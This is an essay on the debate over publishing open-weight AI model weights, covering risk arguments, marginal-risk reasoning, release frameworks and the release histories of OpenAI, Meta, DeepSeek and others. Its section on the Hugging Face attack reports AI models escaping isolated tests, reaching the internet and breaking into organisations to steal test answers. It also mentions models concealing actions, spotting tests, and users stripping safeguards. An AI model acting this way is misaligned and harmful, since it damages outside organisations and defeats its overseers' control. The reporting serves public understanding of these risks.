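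Developers who have built on open models also have a stake in whether new ones are released, whatever their beliefs. About 40% of SlashData's respondents had an open model in production. If future releases were banned, these developers could keep their copies but would not get better versions, while customers of closed models would still get upgrades. They would have good reason to oppose a ban, especially on models they can afford to run. They have much less of a stake in whether companies publish the largest and most dangerous models.

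## How do people weigh openness against the risk of harm?

Most published models are small, and hardly anyone objects to their release. The dispute is over the most capable models, which might help an attacker break into a hospital's computers or a novice make a biological weapon. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian thinks the control Amodei wants to keep would stop very few of the people Amodei fears.

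Both men hold milder views than that exchange suggests. In July 2026 Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". The same month, Mozilla signed Microsoft's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The two men still disagree about what a developer should do when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

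### The case against publishing the most capable weights

The argument for caution starts from the fact that release is permanent and every developer sometimes misjudges a model. In their framework for developers of open-weight models, Tse and colleagues call for "ecosystem-level responses" when a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release. In practice, hosting sites, security teams and the authorities would have to deal with the model while it stayed in circulation.

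Safeguards also protect less once a model's weights are public, because users can run it without the filters a company would put around a hosted version and can train away its refusals. Removing refusals takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that one competent team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else, including amateurs.

Such copies are common. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers labelled "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, download counts include automated requests, and many people want an unfiltered model for writing fiction. The figures are good evidence that people routinely remove safeguards, but they do not measure how much harm follows.

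Harm from open models is hard to measure because developers cannot see what people do with their downloaded copies. A company that hosts a model might notice a customer who asks about the weak points of one power station after another. It can also add a hidden watermark to the model's output so that investigators can trace a fake video or fraudulent email. Someone running a downloaded model can skip the watermark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model and causes harm with it.

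The least familiar worry is that the model itself may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel concluded that "current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own" and to conceal what they do, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. A company that discovered misalignment in a closed model could take it out of service, but copies of an open model would keep running in other firms' products, whose developers might not know about the fault.

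There is little evidence that openness adds to the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues left it off their list of risks because they found "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes its own models and so has a reason to prefer a short list. Still, the best-known escapes of 2026 did involve closed models, though those were also among the most capable models of the time. Developers who wait for evidence about published models will get it only after publication.

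Some people opposed open release without such evidence. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* quotes the AI risk commentator Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called open-sourcing "sheer catastrophe" in 2023, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who predicted that within a few years everyone would find open-sourcing AI "just not wise". Sutskever's prediction about opinion has not come true, since OpenAI itself signed the July letter, though he may still turn out to be right about the danger.

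### Do many eyes find the faults?

Supporters of openness reply that outsiders will find faults that a company misses. The July letter compares AI to open-source software, which it says has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Outsiders do find faults in models, and much of the research on how safeguards fail requires access to the weights. The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to fixing those faults.

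Eric Raymond's rule about many eyes and shallow bugs depends on a chain of events. Somebody notices that a program misbehaves, and somebody else reads the code and finds the cause. A programmer corrects it, and everyone installs the correction. With a model, the chain breaks in several places:

- **Noticing.** Users can report a wrong or dangerous answer, but some faults appear only in rare circumstances, and a model that can recognise a test may hide others.
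- **Finding the cause.** Programmers write software as instructions that another programmer can follow. A model learns from data, so no line of text explains why it gave the answer.
- **Correcting.** The developer has to retrain the model, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.
- **Installing.** A company can update a hosted model for everyone, while people who have downloaded a model may never hear of the new version.

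According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that they would struggle to find from outside. Defenders of the closed models would then have to fix a fault that someone found in a different product.

Outside scrutiny therefore helps the next model more than the copies already in circulation. Tse and colleagues count this benefit among the main reasons to publish, but warn that it "is not automatic", since outsiders need the skill and organisation to act on what they find.

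Amodei accepts much of the July letter but disputes its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the balance to vary by subject, and biology worries him most. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The case for openness is stronger in software, because a defender with a good model can find and fix a flaw within days. The distinction between biology and software seems the most useful one in the dispute, although Amodei offers the biological case as a worry rather than a finding and wants testing to settle it.

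### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an AI agent in its internal systems. It had got in through a malicious dataset and spread over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first asked leading commercial models to analyse the log. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, unable to distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

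The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. It had reduced the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to measure their hacking ability. Without being told to, the models broke out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

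Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively". The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks and thinks the first serious accident will very likely happen inside a leading laboratory. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports evidence for his view. After the attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed tests, as early as April.

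The attack is strong evidence that keeping weights private does not keep a model contained, but much weaker evidence that publishing the most capable weights would be safer. OpenAI's models had their safeguards turned down when they attacked, and anyone with the skill can do the same to a published model. OpenAI was also able to deactivate its unreleased model afterwards and lock the weights away.

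The difficulty of tracing an attack is another reason for caution. When Hugging Face published its first account, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI could identify the model because the attack had come from its own research systems. If a stranger had used a downloaded model, no company would have had records to check.

Hugging Face's defence is a better argument for openness than its attacker, but GLM-5.2 was not the strongest model available. @IT reports that in tests using the same command-line tasks and supporting software, GLM-5.2 completed 67.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 71.9%. Anthropic already sold a stronger model than Opus. Hugging Face needed a good model that would do the work on its own premises, which did not require anyone to have published the best one.

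Closed developers can also give defenders fuller use of their models, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that does this for vetted security teams. This will help with the next attack, but a victim who has not yet joined must apply during an emergency and then send confidential records to another company. Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

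### Who can switch a model off?

Krikorian's main reply to Amodei is that closed developers can cut off only their own customers, because only customers have signed a contract and send requests to the company's servers. Krikorian writes that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Several of the firms that publish the strongest open models are Chinese, and American officials have little power over them.

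Krikorian overstates the first point. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool in attacks on about thirty organisations. The attackers were customers, and Anthropic closed their accounts. Krikorian is right that they could then move to an open model, and the better open models become, the less the ban hinders them.

The June export order, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from every user, shows how customers can lose access to a model. The order came three days after the model's launch and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, ending what Bove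 (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a fragile truce.

Krikorian is right that a business running an open model on its own servers would have lost nothing in those weeks. But such a model protects people better against a supplier than against a government, which could forbid companies to use it. He advises developers to keep an open model ready even while they rely mainly on a closed one. The open model would need to be dependable but could be somewhat weaker.

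The same weeks also showed the value of being able to change a model after launch. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and installed it for every user at once, though the change also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. No developer could have done this for a model whose weights were already public. If the danger had been serious, most people would have been glad that the developer could fix it.

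Supporters of openness also object to the concentration of power. If three or four companies own every strong model, they decide what everyone else may ask and build, and how much they pay. Publishing weights weakens that control, but Krikorian himself thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which he calls the harness and which determines what the model can remember, open and do. @IT reports that in May 2026 one Anthropic model scored 79.8% on a test of command-line work with another firm's harness and 58.0% with Anthropic's own. Two months later the big companies' own harnesses had overtaken the independent ones, so a firm could download excellent weights and still depend on a rival for the software that makes them useful.

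One way to tell whether a view rests on conviction or evidence is to ask what discovery would change it. Krikorian wants developers to "hold the keys to the machines they're building", and statistics about cyberattacks have no bearing on whether they should. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the greater danger of restrictions is their "consequences for innovation and liberty". These arguments come from the free software movement and from older ideas about government. People who accept them may still agree that some models are too dangerous to publish, but they will need more persuading.

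Other claims for openness are predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Researchers could use records of attacks to check whether open models help defenders more than criminals, and could count how often outsiders catch a fault before it does damage. The July letter mixes these predictions with claims about values, so a reader who shares the values may accept the predictions without checking them.

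The case for caution rests on values too. People who want proof of safety before a model is released have decided that an irreversible harm is worse than a lost benefit. A clinic that goes without a useful model may disagree. Each side also has money or influence at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was the most prominent company that did not sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Krikorian says the loudest safety warnings came just as models grew cheap, but adds that this is "not evidence of a conspiracy". Amodei answers that a ban would protect American companies from competition and "has never been my goal".

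### Marginal risk

In defense of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to redeploy Fable 5, so it had a strong incentive to look for such a result. If the result is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from a model that is free to download.

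This is reasoning by marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

The idea lets people with different values argue over the same facts. A free-software campaigner and a security official may never agree on whether users have a right to a model's weights. But both can accept that another model that writes spam adds little risk, because spammers already have plenty of them, and that the first model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would add a great deal. Tse and colleagues use the idea to propose three levels of care. They say developers should test and monitor a model most heavily when it exceeds the best closed models, follow common standards when it matches them, and do much less when it lags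 well behind.

People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of an open model may outweigh the added risk when the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Two people could agree that a release raises the chance of a disaster by one in a million, yet disagree about whether cheaper software for a million small firms justifies that risk.

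The formula also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is only as capable as a leading closed one. The closed model refuses dangerous requests, and its owner bans people who persist, but versions of the published model that do not refuse will soon circulate. A fair comparison is therefore between the new model without its safeguards and what a criminal can actually get today. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

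Krikorian points out that two million open models are already on Hugging Face. This is a convincing argument that releasing another model like them adds little risk, but it doesn't apply to a model more capable than any published so far, because nothing like it is openly available yet.

Each release also raises the baseline risk against which the next is measured. As an invented example, if the yearly chance of a serious attack with AI's help were 1% and each new open model raised it by a tenth of a percentage point, the first developer would increase the existing risk by a tenth. After ten releases the chance would be 2%, so the eleventh developer would increase it by only a twentieth. Each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, even though the first ten had together doubled the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same pattern, in which acceptable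 increases "compound over time into substantial increases in total risk".

A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model in four months can conclude in good faith that publishing now adds only four months of harm. The rival can reason the same way. If both do, dangerous abilities reach the public earlier than either would have chosen alone.

The baseline can also become safer. Tse and colleagues include a society's defences in their assessment, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals have repaired their software and laboratories screen every order for synthetic DNA. They sensibly recommend that developers periodically review whether the total risk has shifted, though no single company is responsible for that total.

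### Positions in between

Many people who have studied the question reject a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes its title from this position. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that supports open models, calls safe open models "public goods", as Amodei does, but accepts that release is irreversible. It proposes thorough testing, staged release and help for defenders. The companies differ mainly over how much testing a powerful model needs and who should judge the result.

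Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even after outsiders have modified the model | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, or offers the model through an API while testing goes on |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

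The line between the zones is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must act. Tse and colleagues set it lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can use filters and bans to reduce the danger. They also want developers to measure what a determined expert could make the model do with access to its weights, rather than how the model behaves as released. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, and reported that even versions it had trained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability.

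Thresholds work only if tests can detect the relevant ability, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Under the framework, developers are also meant to reach "a holistic judgment" rather than rely on a separate test for each factor. This lets them consider context, but a company under commercial pressure may judge its own model leniently.

One simple response to the risk of harm is to delay release. In August 2026 Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Chosen security partners tried it first in controlled conditions, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety checks. This is some evidence that a company committed to open models will accept a delay, although one release does not show that it will do so regularly.

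The benefit of delaying a model's release depends on the danger. A few months with a strong model may let software companies find and fix many of the flaws that criminals would otherwise exploit. The same few months would do little against a new virus, if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. For biological risks, a delay makes sense only if the developer uses it to decide whether to release the model at all.

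Vetted access gives the weights, or deeper use of a hosted model, to people the developer has checked. It meets most of the scientific need for scrutiny without a public download. But one careless recipient can make the weights public. Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and the weights leaked on 3 March. Developers can avoid such leaks by having researchers work on company servers, but then the company decides who can scrutinize its model. People who fear concentrated power will still object to that control.

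Some researchers would rather remove the danger from the model than control who gets it. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and removing the model's refusals is not enough to restore it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a result in which filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times better than safeguards added later, though filtering may also remove some useful knowledge. A user can also still give a filtered model a dangerous document and ask for help with it. Other researchers, including a team from Anthropic and AE Studio, are trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model that a developer could leave out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that this separation has so far worked only at small scale.

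If these methods succeed, developers could publish strong models that know little about weapons, and many of the arguments about safeguards will no longer be persuasive. The methods would not resolve the question of hacking as easily, because a model needs largely the same skills to repair software as to break into it. A model without those skills would have been no use to Hugging Face.

Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. This would leave most open-source projects unaffected. He thinks the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He admits that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

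A testing regime also needs someone with the power to stop a release. Anthropic argued in June that the government should have that power under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order against Fable 5 met none of those standards. Supporters of openness can cite the same episode as a reason not to grant the power, since officials used it on evidence that the company thought trivial. That mistaken order kept users from a closed model for less than three weeks. A mistaken refusal to let a developer publish an open model could last much longer, and a mistaken approval could not be reversed.

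## Have these attitudes changed what companies release?

Since 2019, AI companies have closed models, opened them, and sometimes reversed those decisions. Programmers and researchers who believe in sharing have criticised most of the closures, and people worried about misuse have criticised several of the releases. Companies rarely admit to giving way to either group, and a commercial motive can usually explain the same decision. The best clues to either group's influence are the timing of each release, what the company stood to lose by it, and a few private emails made public during Elon Musk's legal dispute with OpenAI.

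### GPT-2 and the first refusal

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. It published its first language model, GPT-1, in full. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a short opening for several coherent paragraphs, but it withheld the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 8% as many weights, without the training data or training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

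The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai wrote that the field was "usually extremely open" about sharing trained models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was being secretive to attract the press.

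Howard himself was undecided. The previous model had trained for a month on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he estimated that an outsider would need about 80 processors to copy it in the same time. Ten rented servers at about $5,300 each would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after some trial and error. He thought a government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small group trying to detect fake text could not. He also thought that a delay of a couple of months would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker before they publish a flaw.

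Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, objected more firmly in The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the company to publish. He supported restricting destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but argued that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had helped the field grow so fast. If OpenAI thought a delay was necessary, he wanted it to commit to a release date. The same magazine published the opposite view in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

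When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, published a version about a quarter of the full size, and gave the largest versions to selected partners. It released a half-size version in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

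When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported findings from its partners. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version 6.72, so the final release added little to the danger of fake news. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

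These findings do not show that the delay was unnecessary, because criminals had only the weaker versions for most of that time and few people then knew how to use a language model. But the delay gave less and less protection as other groups caught up. OpenAI conceded in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

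The backlash probably affected how OpenAI released GPT-2 more than whether it did. When OpenAI explained its May 2019 decision, it listed demand for the model, the views of outside experts and the likelihood that others would copy it. The first two are community pressure, while the third would have applied even if nobody had complained. Commercial interest explains little, because OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, although it created a for-profit arm the following month.

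Caution also influenced a developer outside OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student, trained his own model the same size as GPT-2 that summer and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI and others. He reports in *Addendum* that his copy was much worse than the original, scoring 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on a standard text-prediction test where lower scores are better. He still withheld it, because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because releasing it would have undermined his argument for care. He gained nothing commercially, so this is unusually clear evidence of a norm changing a release.

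### Volunteers try to replace GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, through an API. It never published the weights, unlike GPT-2's, which it had released in stages. OpenAI said at the time that selling access would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model anyway, and that an API made it easier to stop misuse. Only the last of these reasons had featured in the debate over GPT-2.

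OpenAI had considered this kind of change long before. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, in an email quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*. He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI has since defended its record on similar lines, saying it advances its mission by making its tools widely available.

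Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* says that publishing leading models had been the norm for years, even among larger firms. Google followed that norm with BERT, but it wasn't selling access to language models then, so it had little to lose. Some observers cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* noticed that companies became secretive at the same time as their models became able to earn money.

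Volunteers reacted to GPT-3 by trying to build a public equivalent. Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 a year earlier, helped found EleutherAI in July 2020. The group published models with 2.7 billion and then 6 billion weights in 2021, followed in February 2022 by one with 20 billion, about 11% of GPT-3's size. It relied on computing power donated by Google and CoreWeave, a cloud company. In 2022, more than a thousand researchers used a French public supercomputer to build BLOOM, which matched GPT-3 in size but not in quality. Meta also trained a model of that size, OPT, and gave researchers access to it under a non-commercial licence.

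In January 2023, Ré suggested in *AI's Linux Moment* that such projects might mark the start of an age of large, lasting open-source models. By then, the open-source ethic had produced models that people used. It hadn't persuaded OpenAI to publish GPT-3, but the company had noticed that open models might compete with it.

On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed its board about open source. Willison (2026) reproduces the message, which became public in the court case. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had just become famous for publishing an image generator. Altman thought a release would discourage others from publishing equally strong models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Although OpenAI did not release such a model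 for almost three years, the email is direct evidence that an executive can want to open a model to hold back the people who believe in open models.

### LLaMA and a disputed label

The release of Meta's first Llama model in February 2023 was a compromise between openness and caution. Meta published the code and training details but gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. When the weights leaked a week later, Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but developers were already building on them. Stanford researchers fine-tuned one version to follow instructions, and a programmer wrote software that ran the model on a laptop.

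On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. The leak had made the application process look pointless and shown Meta how many developers wanted the model. Meta could afford to give it to them because it made its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the Llama family gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to their own models. Developers also wrote tools for Llama and found its faults for free.

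Community pressure and Meta's own interests both favored release, so their effects cannot be separated in this case. The case shows that a release can create its own supporters. Before the leak, few people outside research had any stake in whether Meta published language models, but by July thousands did.

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected within days. The licence restricted very large companies and harmful uses, and it barred developers from using the model's output to improve other language models. *Open for Business* (2023) found that the terms "open" and "open source" were often used in AI as "aspiration or marketing" rather than as precise descriptions.

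Meta kept the "open source" label for Llama and most of the restrictions. A company that wants the name without the obligations is still, in a way, acknowledging open-source values, since the name would be worthless if developers didn't care about it. Developers did win some concessions. In July 2024 Meta dropped the ban on using Llama's answers to improve other models, and in October 2026 it announced its newest large model as "open-weight", the term its critics had preferred, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had still been writing about "open source" two months earlier.

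### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's change of course

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well on hard reasoning problems as OpenAI's o1, which customers could use only through OpenAI's services. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model. People could also use R1's answers to train their own models.

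Apart from DeepSeek's record of publishing its earlier models, outsiders had little reason to expect this from a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng described open source as more cultural than commercial, and that explanation fits his company's actions better than most executives' explanations fit theirs. He had no large business to support with free models, and DeepSeek continued to publish its models after it had won paying customers.

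Releasing R1 still had advantages for DeepSeek. Foreign companies that would not send data to a server in China could run the model themselves, and DeepSeek went from little known to famous in a week. Conviction seems the better explanation for its habit of publishing, but it had less to lose by publishing than OpenAI would have had.

Eleven days later, on 31 January, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the highest priority. By the end of March OpenAI had announced plans for an open-weight model, a move Lawfare described as part of a sudden and significant shift in the industry.

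OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Both came under the Apache 2.0 licence, without the restrictions in Llama's licence. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had since published other kinds of models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights.

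The timing suggests that competition mattered more than criticism. Researchers had complained about OpenAI's secrecy for more than five years without getting an open language model, and Altman conceded the point less than two weeks after a rival released one. The smaller gpt-oss model could run on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, close to what he had proposed in a 2022 email. Altman also presented the models as an American foundation for other people's products when many developers were choosing Chinese ones.

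Still, open-source values had some effect on the details of the gpt-oss release. If OpenAI had only wanted to compete with DeepSeek on price, it could have cut its API prices. It chose a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative because developers had learned to look for one. Because of worries about misuse, OpenAI also delayed the release and tested versions it had deliberately trained to cause harm.

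### Meta closes its best model and opens it again

Meta moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers, and in June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. In July Zuckerberg (2025), in *Personal Superintelligence*, promised to give everyone powerful AI, but he also wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* interpreted this as a change of policy.

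On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, but did not release its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg as saying that the Muse family would include open models later. *Life After Llama* reported that developers who had built products on Llama were worried. The engineer Addy Osmani wrote that for many people the decision "landed as a loss". He said he understood why Meta had gone closed but hoped it would reconsider.

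Four months later, on 10 August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that can run on a laptop, and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Mozilla's September report on open-source AI mentions that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the previous six weeks. The passage does not name the lab, but the dates fit Meta, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) also called the announcement a return to Meta's old strategy.

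Zuckerberg explained the decision the same day in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of about 6,500 words. His main argument is that it would be most dangerous for a few laboratories to train powerful models and keep them, because of the power this would give them. In his example, an AI better than any human at hacking would make everyone else's computers unsafe if only one person had it, but if everyone had it, people could use it to repair their own systems. He also wants American open models to be the best in the world, and asks the government to remove obstacles, including limits on training data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. On the timing, he wrote only that Meta would "resume" open releases now that its new laboratory was running.

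Like other arguments for openness, this argument is weaker for biology than for software. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody knows how likely biological attacks are and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases appear. That change would come too late for models Meta had already published.

His two letters are also hard to reconcile. In 2025 he gave safety as a reason to publish less, and in 2026 as a reason to publish more, although models had become far more capable in between. Meta's commercial position explains the sequence better. It closed its models when it hoped to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for paying customers, and Nolan suggests that it returned to openness after its recent models fell short of theirs. She thinks it may also have wanted to reassure investors and gain a political argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse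 Glimmer model* attributes the change to business customers, who faced rising costs and wanted more control over the models they used. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, the commentator M.G. Siegler called the moment "opportune".

On 15 October, Meta released the open-weight model it had promised. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which about 42 billion are active at a time. Running it at home takes two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and said the model met the thresholds in its safety framework.

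Meta has followed the open-source tradition more closely with its small Muse Glimmer models than with the more valuable Muse Spark Open. It published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, so anyone can use the models commercially. Muse Spark Open has its own licence with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free. Other companies, presumably the larger ones, will have to negotiate.

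### What companies gain by giving models away

Some, but not all, of companies' motives for openness depend on open-source values. Recruitment is the clearest example, because publishing attracts researchers only if they care about it. Sutskever's email is often quoted as proof that OpenAI's early openness was insincere. If he was right about recruitment, the email is also evidence that researchers' attitudes changed what OpenAI did, because it had to share its work to hire the people it wanted. Chinese firms that released lesser models to please their staff were under the same pressure.

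Researchers who prefer openness put less pressure on companies that can offer other attractions, such as very high pay. Meta was becoming less open in 2025 when it recruited for its new laboratory with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who would turn down an ordinary salary at a secretive company may well accept one of those packages.

A company that earns its money elsewhere can weaken its rivals by giving away what they sell, whether or not it believes in openness. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted the words in Zuckerberg's August letter and found "balance of power" 23 times and "advertising" not once, although Meta had earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. Free models threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue much more than Meta's. Research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that open models cost 70% to 90%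 less to use than closed models of similar ability, and that customers on one marketplace moved between the two as prices and abilities changed, so a free model can take sales from a competitor's paid one.

An open-source advocate made a related criticism to Chan and Ortutay (2026). He agreed with Zuckerberg that people need shared access to AI to protect against hacking. But he said that if everyone used AI systems Meta designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open source. Developers would depend on one company's decisions about what to train and when to stop.

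Chip makers and cloud companies have a simpler reason to support open models, which is that people need hardware to run them. Meta listed seven companies that offered Muse Spark Open through an API on the first day, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft made the weights available through their cloud services. The model's software supports chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia also publishes its own models, and it can profit from them even if every customer downloads them for free. These companies would probably support open models in any culture, as long as the models needed a lot of computing power.

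American companies now most readily cite competition with China as their reason for releasing open weights. That competition would explain why OpenAI returned to open weights after R1 and why Meta did so when Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were close to the best American ones. It may also be a convenient reason, since it appeals to the officials who decide what companies may release. Companies gave other reasons when China was not a serious competitor. Google published BERT and Meta published Llama 2 before Chinese models had many users in the United States.

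### What investors seem to expect

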